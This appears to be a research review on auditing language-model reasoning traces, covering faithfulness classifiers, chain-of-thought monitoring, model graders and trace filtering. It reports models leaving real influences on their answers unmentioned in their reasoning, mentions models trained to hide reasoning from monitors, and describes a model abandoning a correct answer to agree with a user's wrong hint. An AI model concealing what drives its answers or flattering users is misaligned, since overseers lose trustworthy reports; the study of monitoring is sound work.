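| Word patterns | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Word patterns and panel | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Between the second method and the third, Qwen3.5-27B fell from first to seventh of the 12 models, and OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1's rates here are far above the 39% in Anthropic's study, but that study used different prompts and a different version of the model.

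The classifiers disagreed most about hints that gave someone's opinion. The second method counted 97.3% of the traces with these hints as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The second method alone accepted 883 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone accepted two. In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that a professor suggested B and that careful analysis also leads to B. The word search accepts this trace because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

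Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for an audit, since the model had given a different answer before the hint appeared, and a claim of independent analysis may hide that. But some switches could have happened by chance, and there were no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate. The figures for the word search also contain an error somewhere, because its rates for the separate hint types average about 82%, not 74.4%. The comparison between the other two classifiers doesn't depend on those figures.

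### When the model needs its reasoning

Hint studies mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Some researchers argue that reasoning traces are more trustworthy on harder tasks, because a model that needs its reasoning to reach the answer can't be justifying an answer it already had. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), using four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families with up to 31 billion parameters. The tasks included diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records and identifying an Olympic athlete's sport from a physical profile.

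They removed one detail at a time from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 traces with and without it. If the model is right with probability p₁ when the detail is present and p₀ when it is absent, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of right answers that the detail must have influenced. With p₁ = 50% and p₀ = 40%, R is 20%. If only 2% of the traces behind right answers use the detail in their reasoning, most of its influence has gone unmentioned. Bürger and colleagues treated reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it.

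On the thyroid records, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's right answers in such cases, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the traces included either as a reason. A language model judged whether they did, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 93–95% of a sample. The patient's sex and age also went largely unmentioned in a separate set of diagnosis problems.

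A model might depend on its trace for most of the diagnosis but still factor in a detail such as the patient's sex at the very end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the detail and added it to the prompt only at the point where the answer settled. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the effect therefore came through the trace, as it did for the unmentioned hints in Zaman and Srivastava's swaps.

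Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more revealing when a behaviour needs many consecutive steps of its own. In earlier tests that probably met this condition, monitors detected the behaviour almost perfectly. If Bürger and colleagues are right, a trace is more likely to expose a long plan than a small bias. They make an exception for models whose reasoning is illegible or whose training rewarded them for hiding it.

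The method can't identify which individual traces a detail influenced. If a model is right 40% of the time when it isn't given the patient's sex and 50% of the time when it is, nobody can tell which right answers are the extra ones. It also can't show that a detail had no influence, so a model that cited every detail in every trace would get a perfect score.

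## How far graders of reasoning can be trusted

A grader given the correct answer can seem good at finding faulty reasoning when it has only detected a wrong final answer. The clearest evidence comes from the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, in which the same models graded the same traces with and without the correct answer.

### Grading with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard problems. They kept those that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, then dropped any that proved ill-posed or ambiguous. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked through the remaining 79 in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. The models made all the errors in these traces themselves; none were planted.

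Each trace received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step, if any. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two models separately debated all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's independent labels. The lead author then combined the two sets, settling disagreements without knowing which set each label came from. A false claim counted as an error even if the model corrected it later in the trace, but a plausible claim without proof did not. The final labels showed errors in 107 traces, 24 of which had the right answer.

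Eight other models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then graded the traces under five conditions. In answer-blind grading, they saw only the question and the trace. In the second condition, they also saw the reference answer, with a warning that it might be wrong. In the third, they were told that the answer was certified correct, but that a right answer can follow a false step. In the fourth, they saw the certified answer only after giving a blind verdict. In the fifth, they saw the trace one step at a time, with no answer.

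| What the grader saw | Mean balanced accuracy | Faulty traces where it named the exact first false step |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified answer after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 19.6% |

When graders were given the certified answer, their average sensitivity rose from 61.9% to 83.6% and their specificity from 65.5% to 75.7%, so they were not just flagging more. They improved less at locating errors, and the share of faulty traces on which they flagged a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would happen if graders worked backwards from a wrong answer, but the study didn't test that explanation.

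### What comparing answers can achieve

A program that only compared final answers with the certified ones, and flagged every mismatch, would have beaten the graders' average. All 83 traces with wrong answers contained errors, so it would have caught 83 of the 107 faulty traces, a sensitivity of 77.6%. All 130 sound traces had right answers, so it would have flagged none of them, a specificity of 100%. Its balanced accuracy would have been (0.776 + 1) / 2, or 0.888, but it would have missed all 24 faulty traces with right answers.

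The score depends entirely on the mix of traces. If the numbers were reversed, with 24 faulty traces ending in wrong answers and 83 in right ones, the same program would score 0.612.

The real graders improved similarly. On traces with wrong answers, seeing the certified answer raised their average sensitivity by 29.9 points, and each grader caught between 85.5% and 98.8% of these traces. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than guessing when the answer was hidden, reached 96.2%, close to Claude Fable 5's 98.8%.

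When graders knew the answer, their average sensitivity on the 24 faulty traces with right answers went from about 52% to about 44%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so sensitivity may not have really declined, but it showed no sign of the large gain seen elsewhere. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at traces with right answers, balanced accuracy barely changed (0.586 to 0.597). Knowing the answer made graders more likely to pass any trace that matched it, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

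Having graders commit to a verdict before seeing the certified answer didn't remove the problem. Once they saw it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty right-answer traces they had passed. They also withdrew some correct flags. Compared with asking for a second look, revealing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 percentage points on sound traces and by 18.9 points on faulty traces with right answers.

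### Certifying a wrong answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also changed which answer the graders were told was correct while keeping the trace the same. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they told seven of the graders that the trace's own answer was known to be correct. The flagging rate was 65.9 points lower than when the graders were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

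Even the strongest graders flagged far fewer of these traces when shown the false certificate. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% with the answer hidden and 26.8% with the certificate, while Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.3% to 19.2%. Both ended up below the lowest rate for any grader with the answer hidden, which was 36.6% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Some deference to the certificate is reasonable, because 45% of all traces in this collection contained errors but only 16% of those with right answers did. That doesn't justify ignoring an error the grader could already find. In 177 cases, a grader had identified the first false step with the answer hidden. It passed the trace in two of those cases when given the true certificate and in 98 when given the false one.

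The reverse test used 50 sound traces, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Telling the grader that the wrong answer was correct raised flagging by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader objected to an intermediate step instead of the conclusion. Someone reading such a critique would see an objection to a specific step, with no hint that a faulty answer key had prompted it. Answer keys do contain mistakes, and this study's own reference answers included some.

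The false-certificate results are the study's most reliable, because they compare verdicts on identical traces. The tests on wrong-answer traces depend mainly on labels of whether the final answer was right, and the physicists and the debating models agreed on that for 95.6% of the traces they both labelled. The finding about faulty traces with right answers is weaker because it rests on 24 traces, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Only two of the 24 contained load-bearing errors. Graders caught those two 87.5% of the time with the answer hidden and 56.2% with it certified, but two traces are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The labellers also knew the reference answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in traces that ended correctly.

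All the errors were ordinary mistakes in physics, and no model was trying to deceive a grader. Claude Fable 5's high scores need a little caution too, because another Claude model helped produce the labels and the lead author accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed traces. Leaving Fable 5 out doesn't change the main results.

### Where human experts disagree

Before the main study, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step where the error occurred only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

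These agreement figures don't correct for chance. The final labels mark 45% of traces as containing errors. If annotators flagged traces at that rate, they would agree about half the time by chance, and 85.9% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.72. On the same assumption, the 79.3% agreement between the physicists and the debating models in the main study gives a kappa of about 0.58. When the physicists and the models both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices.

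Unclear labels explain some of the graders' trouble in locating errors. On the 19 traces where the physicists and the debating models all picked the same step as the final label, answer-blind graders found it 38.2% of the time, up from 26.1% overall. Those were probably the clearest errors, and the graders still missed most of them.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested a coherence rating in the pilot but dropped it because annotators gave the same value 92.2% of the time. Annotators can agree closely on such a rating even when it is almost useless to an auditor for identifying faulty traces.

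Clinical educators have had similar difficulties. Jiang and colleagues describe IDEA, a tool for scoring the reasoning in trainees' hospital notes. Its reliability ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 would mean that scores depended only on the notes, not on the rater. A revised version reached 0.84. These results come from different studies, but they suggest that better instructions can make experts more consistent.

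### When model graders agree

Norman and colleagues ran the widest audit of model graders, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies. They had the models compare pairs of responses, not look for errors in reasoning traces. They also suppressed the graders' own reasoning where they could, so the results may understate what current reasoning models can do.

On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every model. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench, which asks graders to pick the better of two responses.

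On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 85% raw agreement but a kappa of about 0.48, and chance does not seem to explain the whole gap. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a verdict can favor either reply or be a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons, so ties probably account for most of the difference. An auditor who reads "85% agreement" therefore needs to know which cases the figure excludes.

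In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three model graders scored responses from 0 to 4. All three gave the same score on 65% to 81% of ratings, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 to 0.39. Many scores were near the top of the scale, where graders could agree without distinguishing much between responses.

A grader's performance on one test can also be a poor predictor of its performance on another. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas (0.489 and 0.465), and Llama ranked fifth of the 21 graders. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.875 and 0.283, and Llama ranked 20th. A hospital that chose a grader for how well it predicts people's preferences could end up with one that is poor at recognising correct answers.

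### Biases in consistent graders

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. To measure it on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders and recorded how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. This gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest score for giving the same verdict on repeated runs (0.992), because it kept repeating the same bias. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

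This matters most when a grader must choose the better of two traces. Grading one trace at a time avoids the bias. Norman and colleagues found little preference for longer responses in any of the 21 models, though they tested for it with only one prompt. That preference was a serious concern with earlier graders.

Models accept steps that sound right, which threatens trace grading more directly. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini explained its verdicts on deliberately altered steps. When the model missed an alteration, it tended to say that the step followed from the previous one. The altered steps it accepted more often contained procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained concrete mathematics it could check.

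Graders may also supply missing steps in an argument. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, but never cites the rule that links those facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the model graders passed it. Madiraju similarly found that models rarely object when someone deletes a required step.

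### Yes-or-no checklists

Replacing broad ratings with specific questions can make graders more consistent. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people chose the qualities to assess and wrote initial yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o added more questions and filtered out unsuitable ones. A grader then answered the remaining questions, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

Lee and colleagues compared checklists with G-Eval, which asks for a rating on a numerical scale. Across 12 models, checklists raised kappa from 0.19 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 for dialogue. The paper's headline gain of 0.45 is close to the average gain across groups of models in another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Jiang and colleagues describe that gain as raw agreement, but alpha and kappa both correct for chance. Even with checklists, the smallest models agreed poorly, with kappas of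 0.24 and 0.17.

Accuracy also improved, but less than agreement did and less consistently. On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On dialogue, Mistral-Small's correlation with human scores fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

Other evidence on checklists is mixed. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, scores from different evaluators correlated at 0.52 when they used checklists and 0.29 when they used broader rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, cites a study in which yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested six ways of generating checklists and found that none made a significant difference when eight models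 scored responses directly. Checklists did help several models compare pairs of responses, mainly when they were used only for cases where the grader's repeated verdicts disagreed.

None of these results comes from searching reasoning traces for errors. Checklists could still suit that task, because a question such as "Does the trace convert the weight to kilograms?" draws attention to a missing step. But the scoring rule would have to change. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a chatbot says "really cool" about a concert so bad that it led to a lawsuit. Its reply fails the question about staying on topic but passes the other seven, for a score of 0.88. On a dosing checklist, a trace with a wrong unit conversion should fail, however many other items it passes.

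### Models that judge their own reasoning

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models applied concepts the same way when writing and judging. Each model produced something to a specification, such as a right answer with a flawed reason, and then judged whether its output met that specification. The study covered 491 concepts and corrected the agreement between writing and judging for chance, as kappa does.

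For right answers with wrong reasons, the average was 0.58, which corresponds to 79% raw agreement if chance is 50%. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. For right answers with incomplete reasons, the average appears to have been −0.08, slightly worse than chance. A low score doesn't show which role failed. GPT-5 may have judged badly, or it may have written a sound reason when it was trying to write a flawed one.

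High agreement did not guarantee safety either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the agreement scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that were more self-consistent repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for medical exam performance (p = 0.036). The pattern held between models but not between concepts within one model, so the effective sample is ten models. A tendency to approve everything could also raise some of the agreement scores. Even so, a model's approval of its own explanation is not an independent check, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also hide it.

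The physics study found no clear sign that graders favoured traces from their own model family. But each comparison had only 32 to 55 traces, so the study could not detect differences smaller than about 20 points. Using a different model as the grader is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show how much it helps.

### Choosing a grading arrangement

The evidence favours grading the reasoning before revealing the answer. The auditor can then show the grader a trusted answer in a second pass. In the physics study, graders located more errors with this two-pass arrangement than with any other tested, but it roughly doubles the number of model calls. The auditor needs to keep both verdicts because the second pass can lead a grader to withdraw a correct objection. The auditor also needs to report results separately for faulty traces with right answers, or graders' success on traces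 with wrong answers will hide their failures on these.

Another easy test is to repeat some grades with a deliberately wrong certified answer. If the verdict changes while the trace stays the same, the grader is relying on the answer. For model graders in general, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of paired responses, repeating each judgment at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks of different kinds.

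A strong grader is worth paying for. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging a trace usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the grader has to verify many intermediate steps. The answer-blind results from the physics study support this. The last two columns apply those results to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 traces, 100 of them faulty.

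| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Traces flagged | Flagged traces that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 108 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 237 | 32% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 189 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 476 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 927 | 10% |

If experts review every flagged trace, a cheap grader can cost more overall than an expensive one. In April 2026, list prices for the models in Norman and colleagues' audit ran from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. At the highest price, reading a 3,000-token trace costs 1.5 cents, plus the cost of the grader's output. An expert's time costs far more. Llama 3.3 70B would flag more than four times as many traces for expert review as Claude Fable 5, while catching fewer faulty ones.

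Grading a trace while the model is still writing it is harder. In the physics study's step-by-step condition, where a single flagged step counted against the whole trace, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound traces. A system that must stop an action before the trace is complete therefore can't assume that its grader will be as accurate as it was on finished traces.

Human review needs at least two experts for each trace in a sample, and a third person to settle disagreements. Even a university physics department could not get a physicist's label for 63 of the 237 traces. The sample should include traces that the model grader passed. In the invented batch, experts who read only the flagged traces would miss the 27 faulty ones that Claude Fable 5 would pass.

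## Using checks of reasoning to select, withhold or escalate answers

A system can check a model's reasoning while the model is answering and act on the result. It can discard a reasoning trace before voting on the answer, choose between competing lines of reasoning, send criticism back to the model, stop a trace partway or pass the case to a person. Most of these actions can also lose a correct answer, so evaluations of a check have to count the correct answers it loses as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

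### Discarding traces before the vote

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried filtering reasoning traces written by GPT-3.5 Turbo by checking each step. The model numbered the facts in the question and the steps of its answer, and noted which facts and earlier steps each step relied on. The same model then judged each step three times, seeing only the material that the step cited, and the majority verdict decided whether the step passed. The system kept a trace only if every step passed, then chose the answer by a vote among the traces it had kept. If it had kept none, it could answer "unknown".

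Showing the checker less text made it much better at finding errors. When it read ordinary traces whole, it passed 97% of the sound ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. With the numbered format, it caught 54% of the faulty traces and passed 85% of the sound ones.

Even so, final-answer accuracy fell slightly with the filter on, from 93.0% to 92.6% on a task that involved joining the last letters of words. Ling and colleagues attribute much of the drop to discarded traces that had right answers. In one, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only one of the two facts it had used, an omission that gives no reason to doubt the answer. The checker also wrongly rejected 15% of sound traces in the verification test, and losing sound traces would weaken any vote.

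The filter also missed cases where the model misread the question. When asked how many pennies a girl had, the model converted her quarters into cents and added them to the total, and the checker did not flag the error. The dosing trace that treats 66 pounds as 66 kg contains a similar mistake.

A gentler option is to keep every trace and give some votes more weight. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) gives the rule as

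ŷ = argmax over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y] · f(x, zᵢ, yᵢ)

where f is a trained verifier's estimate of the probability that trace zᵢ leads to the right answer to question x. Discarding traces is the special case in which f is always 0 or 1. The verifier learned from traces labelled by their final answers, so, as with Math-Shepherd, its training would reward a misread weight that still led to the right dose.

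### When filtering lowers accuracy

A filter can do harm even if it never rejects a sound trace. Suppose a model writes ten traces for the 66-pound child. Three are sound and give 400 mg. In another three, the model misreads the weight as 66 kg but applies the maximum dose, so it also answers 400 mg. In the other four, it converts the weight correctly, calculates 450 mg and never mentions the maximum. A majority vote selects the correct dose, 400 mg, by six to four.

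A step checker then discards the three traces that misread the weight. It passes the four that answer 450 mg because their written calculations are correct and their fault is a missing step, which checkers often overlook. The selected answer changes from the right one to 450 mg, which now wins by four votes to three, even though the share of sound traces has risen from 30% to 43%.

The table extends the example to 100 questions with ten traces each. The filter catches every false step but no missing steps, and the wrong traces for any one question all give the same answer.

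| Number of questions | Sound, right answer | False step, right answer | False step, wrong answer | Missing step, wrong answer | Vote without filter | Vote with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Right | Right |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Wrong | Right |

Filtering raises the share of sound traces from 71% to 94% but lowers accuracy from 92% to 88%. If the system shows users one random trace from the winning side, filtering reduces the number of right answers with unsound reasoning from about six to none, but adds four wrong answers.

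Let w be the harm from a wrong answer and u the harm from a right answer with unsound reasoning. The trade is worth making when 6u > 4w, so u must be more than two thirds of w, which is a high bar. If people use only the answer, u is close to zero and the plain vote is better. But u could approach w where staff reuse the reasoning, such as when a pharmacist takes the patient's weight from the trace to calculate the dose of the next drug.

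The filter looks much better if the system is allowed to withhold answers. Suppose it answers only when at least two thirds of the remaining traces agree, and otherwise passes the case to a pharmacist. It answers 80 questions and refers 20 without the filter, and answers 88 and refers 12 with it. All the answers it gives are right in both cases, so the filter avoids eight referrals without reducing accuracy. This result depends on the close vote in the second row. If traces with the missing step had outnumbered the sound ones by two to one, the system would have released the wrong dose.

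### When a checker should overturn the vote

A system can also use a checker to choose between answers without changing the reasoning traces. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four samples per problem from small open-weight models and used a stronger model as the checker only when the samples disagreed. The checker received one trace for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each trace relied on, state whether they matched the question, and decide whether the trace was sound. If no trace passed on every point, the system kept the majority answer.

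The tests covered 2,918 cases from three test sets, each case being one small model's attempt at one problem. The method raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over majority voting. It corrected 148 wrong majority answers and replaced only four correct ones with wrong ones. When the small models checked their own samples under the same instructions, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. They judged their own traces sound roughly ten times as often as the stronger checker did. The stronger checker had an advantage on some problems, which were altered versions it had already solved while the researchers were building the test. But the method also beat majority voting on the unaltered problems, by 2.8 to 6.7 points.

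Agrawal and colleagues give a rule for when a favourable verdict on a minority answer should overturn the vote:

Λ > ρ(vₘ) / ρ(v꜀)

Here Λ is how many times more likely the verdict is for a right answer than for a wrong one, and ρ(v) is the odds that an answer with v votes is right. The majority answer has vₘ votes and its challenger has v꜀. Suppose answers with three of the four votes are right 80% of the time (odds of 4) and answers with one vote are right 10% of the time (odds of 1/9). Then Λ must exceed 36 for the challenger to replace the majority answer. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a Λ of 9, so its approval should not overturn a three-to-one vote.

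The requirement to quote facts did not explain the gains, because the same checker did even better, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, when it reasoned freely and then picked an answer. The checker's strength mattered more than the format it had to follow.

### How AgentAuditor compares lines of reasoning

AgentAuditor, by contrast, relies heavily on structure. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it for systems in which several models, called agents, work on the same question. Suppose two agents treat the child's weight as 66 kg and answer 990 mg, while a third converts the weight to kilograms and answers 400 mg. AgentAuditor would handle the disagreement as follows.

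1. Software splits the traces into steps and represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers. It merges similar steps that follow the same earlier ones, which turns the traces into a tree. All three agents start by restating the question, so they share the first part of the tree.
2. The software marks each point where the tree branches. Here, two agents go on to write "66 × 15 = 990" and the third writes "66 pounds is 30 kg".
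3. For each such point, it collects the shared steps, the next few steps on each branch and the number of agents behind each branch.
4. A model called the auditor picks a branch. It considers factual accuracy, logic, the question's constraints, the assumptions made and how concise the reasoning is, and its instructions tell it not to go by popularity. It should pick the third agent's branch, because the question gives the weight in pounds.
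5. The auditor repeats this at later branching points until it reaches an answer. An optional setting keeps several branches open. If they lead to different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself.

The merging step could hide disagreements that matter. For example, the software might treat "the child weighs 66 pounds" and "the child weighs 66 kilograms" as the same reasoning step because they differ by only one word.

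Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong answer. They balanced the examples so that it could not just learn to follow the majority. The labels came from final answers, so a branch that reached the right answer by luck was labeled good. The results below also measure the correctness of answers, not the soundness of the chosen traces. The first four rows are averages over four multi-agent systems.

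| Test set | Majority voting | Single model judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 17.8% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 68.3% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue (questions combining several facts) | 29.8% | 30.5% | 34.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.9% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

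The single judge changed too many right answers to wrong ones. The published rates imply that, on about 3,000 TriviaQA questions, it corrected about 150 wrong votes but made about 190 right ones wrong. AgentAuditor corrected slightly fewer, about 140, but made only about 30 right ones wrong.

Even without training, AgentAuditor beat the single judge by 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 2.4 on TriviaQA, and training added about the same amount again. Comparing branches therefore seems to help, although Agrawal and colleagues found that their structured check did worse than free reasoning. Their check gives the judge a long form to complete, whereas AgentAuditor reduces what the judge has to read.

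No such method could have corrected most of the voting errors, because no agent had found the right answer in 83% of the errors on MuSiQue and 76% of those on TriviaQA. The gains were also smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose votes were already at least 92% accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that a structured audit can look more reliable than a vote and lead people to trust it too much. They recommend further checks or human oversight in high-stakes use.

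### Sending criticism back to the model

In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), an auditor that does not see the correct answer criticises a trace and lets the model revise it, rather than choosing between traces. The auditor scores four things from 0 to 1: whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the trace considers alternatives, and whether the evidence suits the kind of causal claim being made. A trace that used only a correlation to argue that a treatment works would score badly on the last of these.

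A weighted average of the four gives a reasonableness score, with a target of 0.8. If the trace reaches the target and the auditor finds no other fault, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the auditor sends a critique and the model tries again, for up to five rounds. If the score is still too low, the system declines to answer and lists the missing evidence, which Chang and Geng call informed refusal.

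The researchers first gave six models 500 school mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint. The hint lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points, and a firmly worded critique recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B calculated 45 but answered 50 to agree with the user. When the auditor pointed out the mismatch, the model went back to 45. A blind check suits this kind of fault well because the contradiction is visible in the text.

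Critique also turned correct answers into wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly worked out that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. A polite auditor asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant the model had missed a setup fee, and the model invented one. Chang and Geng blame the polite tone, but the critique also argued for the wrong answer, so this example can't show whether the tone or the argument caused the error.

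| Critique | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 88 | 49 |
| Firm | 32 | 46 |

These counts come from 5,996 trials, about half with each tone, and they do not match the reported accuracy figures. Firm critique produced a net gain of 14 answers, or about half a percentage point, whereas the reported gains average about four points. The study also had no comparison group of models that tried again without critique. Firm critique may well help, but the study does not establish by how much.

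Results were worse when the models had to judge causal claims. The most demanding version of the critique named the suspected error and required the model to draw a causal diagram before answering. It raised accuracy by 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.2 points, which could be chance. The five models abandoned 21% to 32% of their right answers and failed to correct about half of the errors the auditor detected. Some critiques were wrong. For example, only a third of the auditor's diagnoses of selection bias were correct.

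Whether critique helped depended on which model graded the responses. It produced a net gain of 93 right answers across the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but a net loss of 32 when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

In 51 causal cases, none of the five models recovered from its error after any critique. Chang and Geng attribute 17 of these cases to confounding, where a third factor explains an apparent effect, and 16 to using correlations as evidence about interventions. Eight had no reasoning to check, and the other ten had various faults. They conclude that an auditor can expose a contradiction between a trace and its answer but cannot repair a trace that is coherent but wrong. The dosing trace with the misread weight makes this plausible because its answer follows from its working.

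The figure of 51 probably overstates the problem, though. In at least two of the cases, the auditor recorded a correct verdict and objected only that the model did not name the confounder. The eight cases without a trace also provide little evidence about the limits of checking reasoning.

### Stopping a trace or calling a person

Some faults, such as a model getting stuck in a loop, are worth catching before the trace is finished. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) run a monitor alongside the answering model. After each step, the monitor receives the question and everything written so far, and reports any error with a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator, the system halts the trace. The monitor is instructed not to flag guesses or questions the model asks itself, which should keep ordinary exploration from being halted.

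The best of four monitors located the first error in 84.9% of faulty traces, compared with 68.8% for a process reward model. Many of those errors came from deliberate attacks, some of which leave obvious signs such as endless repetition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues leave to future work how often the monitor halts a sound trace, which matters more to anyone planning to use it. A small false-alarm rate per step adds up over a long trace. Halting at the first false step also prevents the model from correcting itself.

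A false alarm does less harm when the system passes a case to a person, because it takes some of that person's time but leaves the answer intact. The system still has to decide which cases to pass on. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called R2PE. It has about 38,300 questions from eight datasets, each with five responses from one of six models, and the task is to predict whether the majority answer is wrong.

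The simplest method is to count how many responses agree. Xu, Diao and colleagues rescaled this count and averaged it with a measure of how far the five responses support or contradict one another. In one example, four of five responses said that an actor was American, but they disagreed about who the actor was. The combined score flagged the problem, although the answer looked safe from the count alone. Across the benchmark, combining the two measures raised the F1 score for finding wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points.

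Later work has looked for better signals, with mixed results. Bahuguna tried two tests that need little computation for deciding when to vote, but neither could prevent voting from doing harm. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* reports that the best predictor of correctness in most of its tests was whether an answer recurred after the model rewrote part of its trace. The results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a stronger independent checker is more useful than another judgment from the same model.

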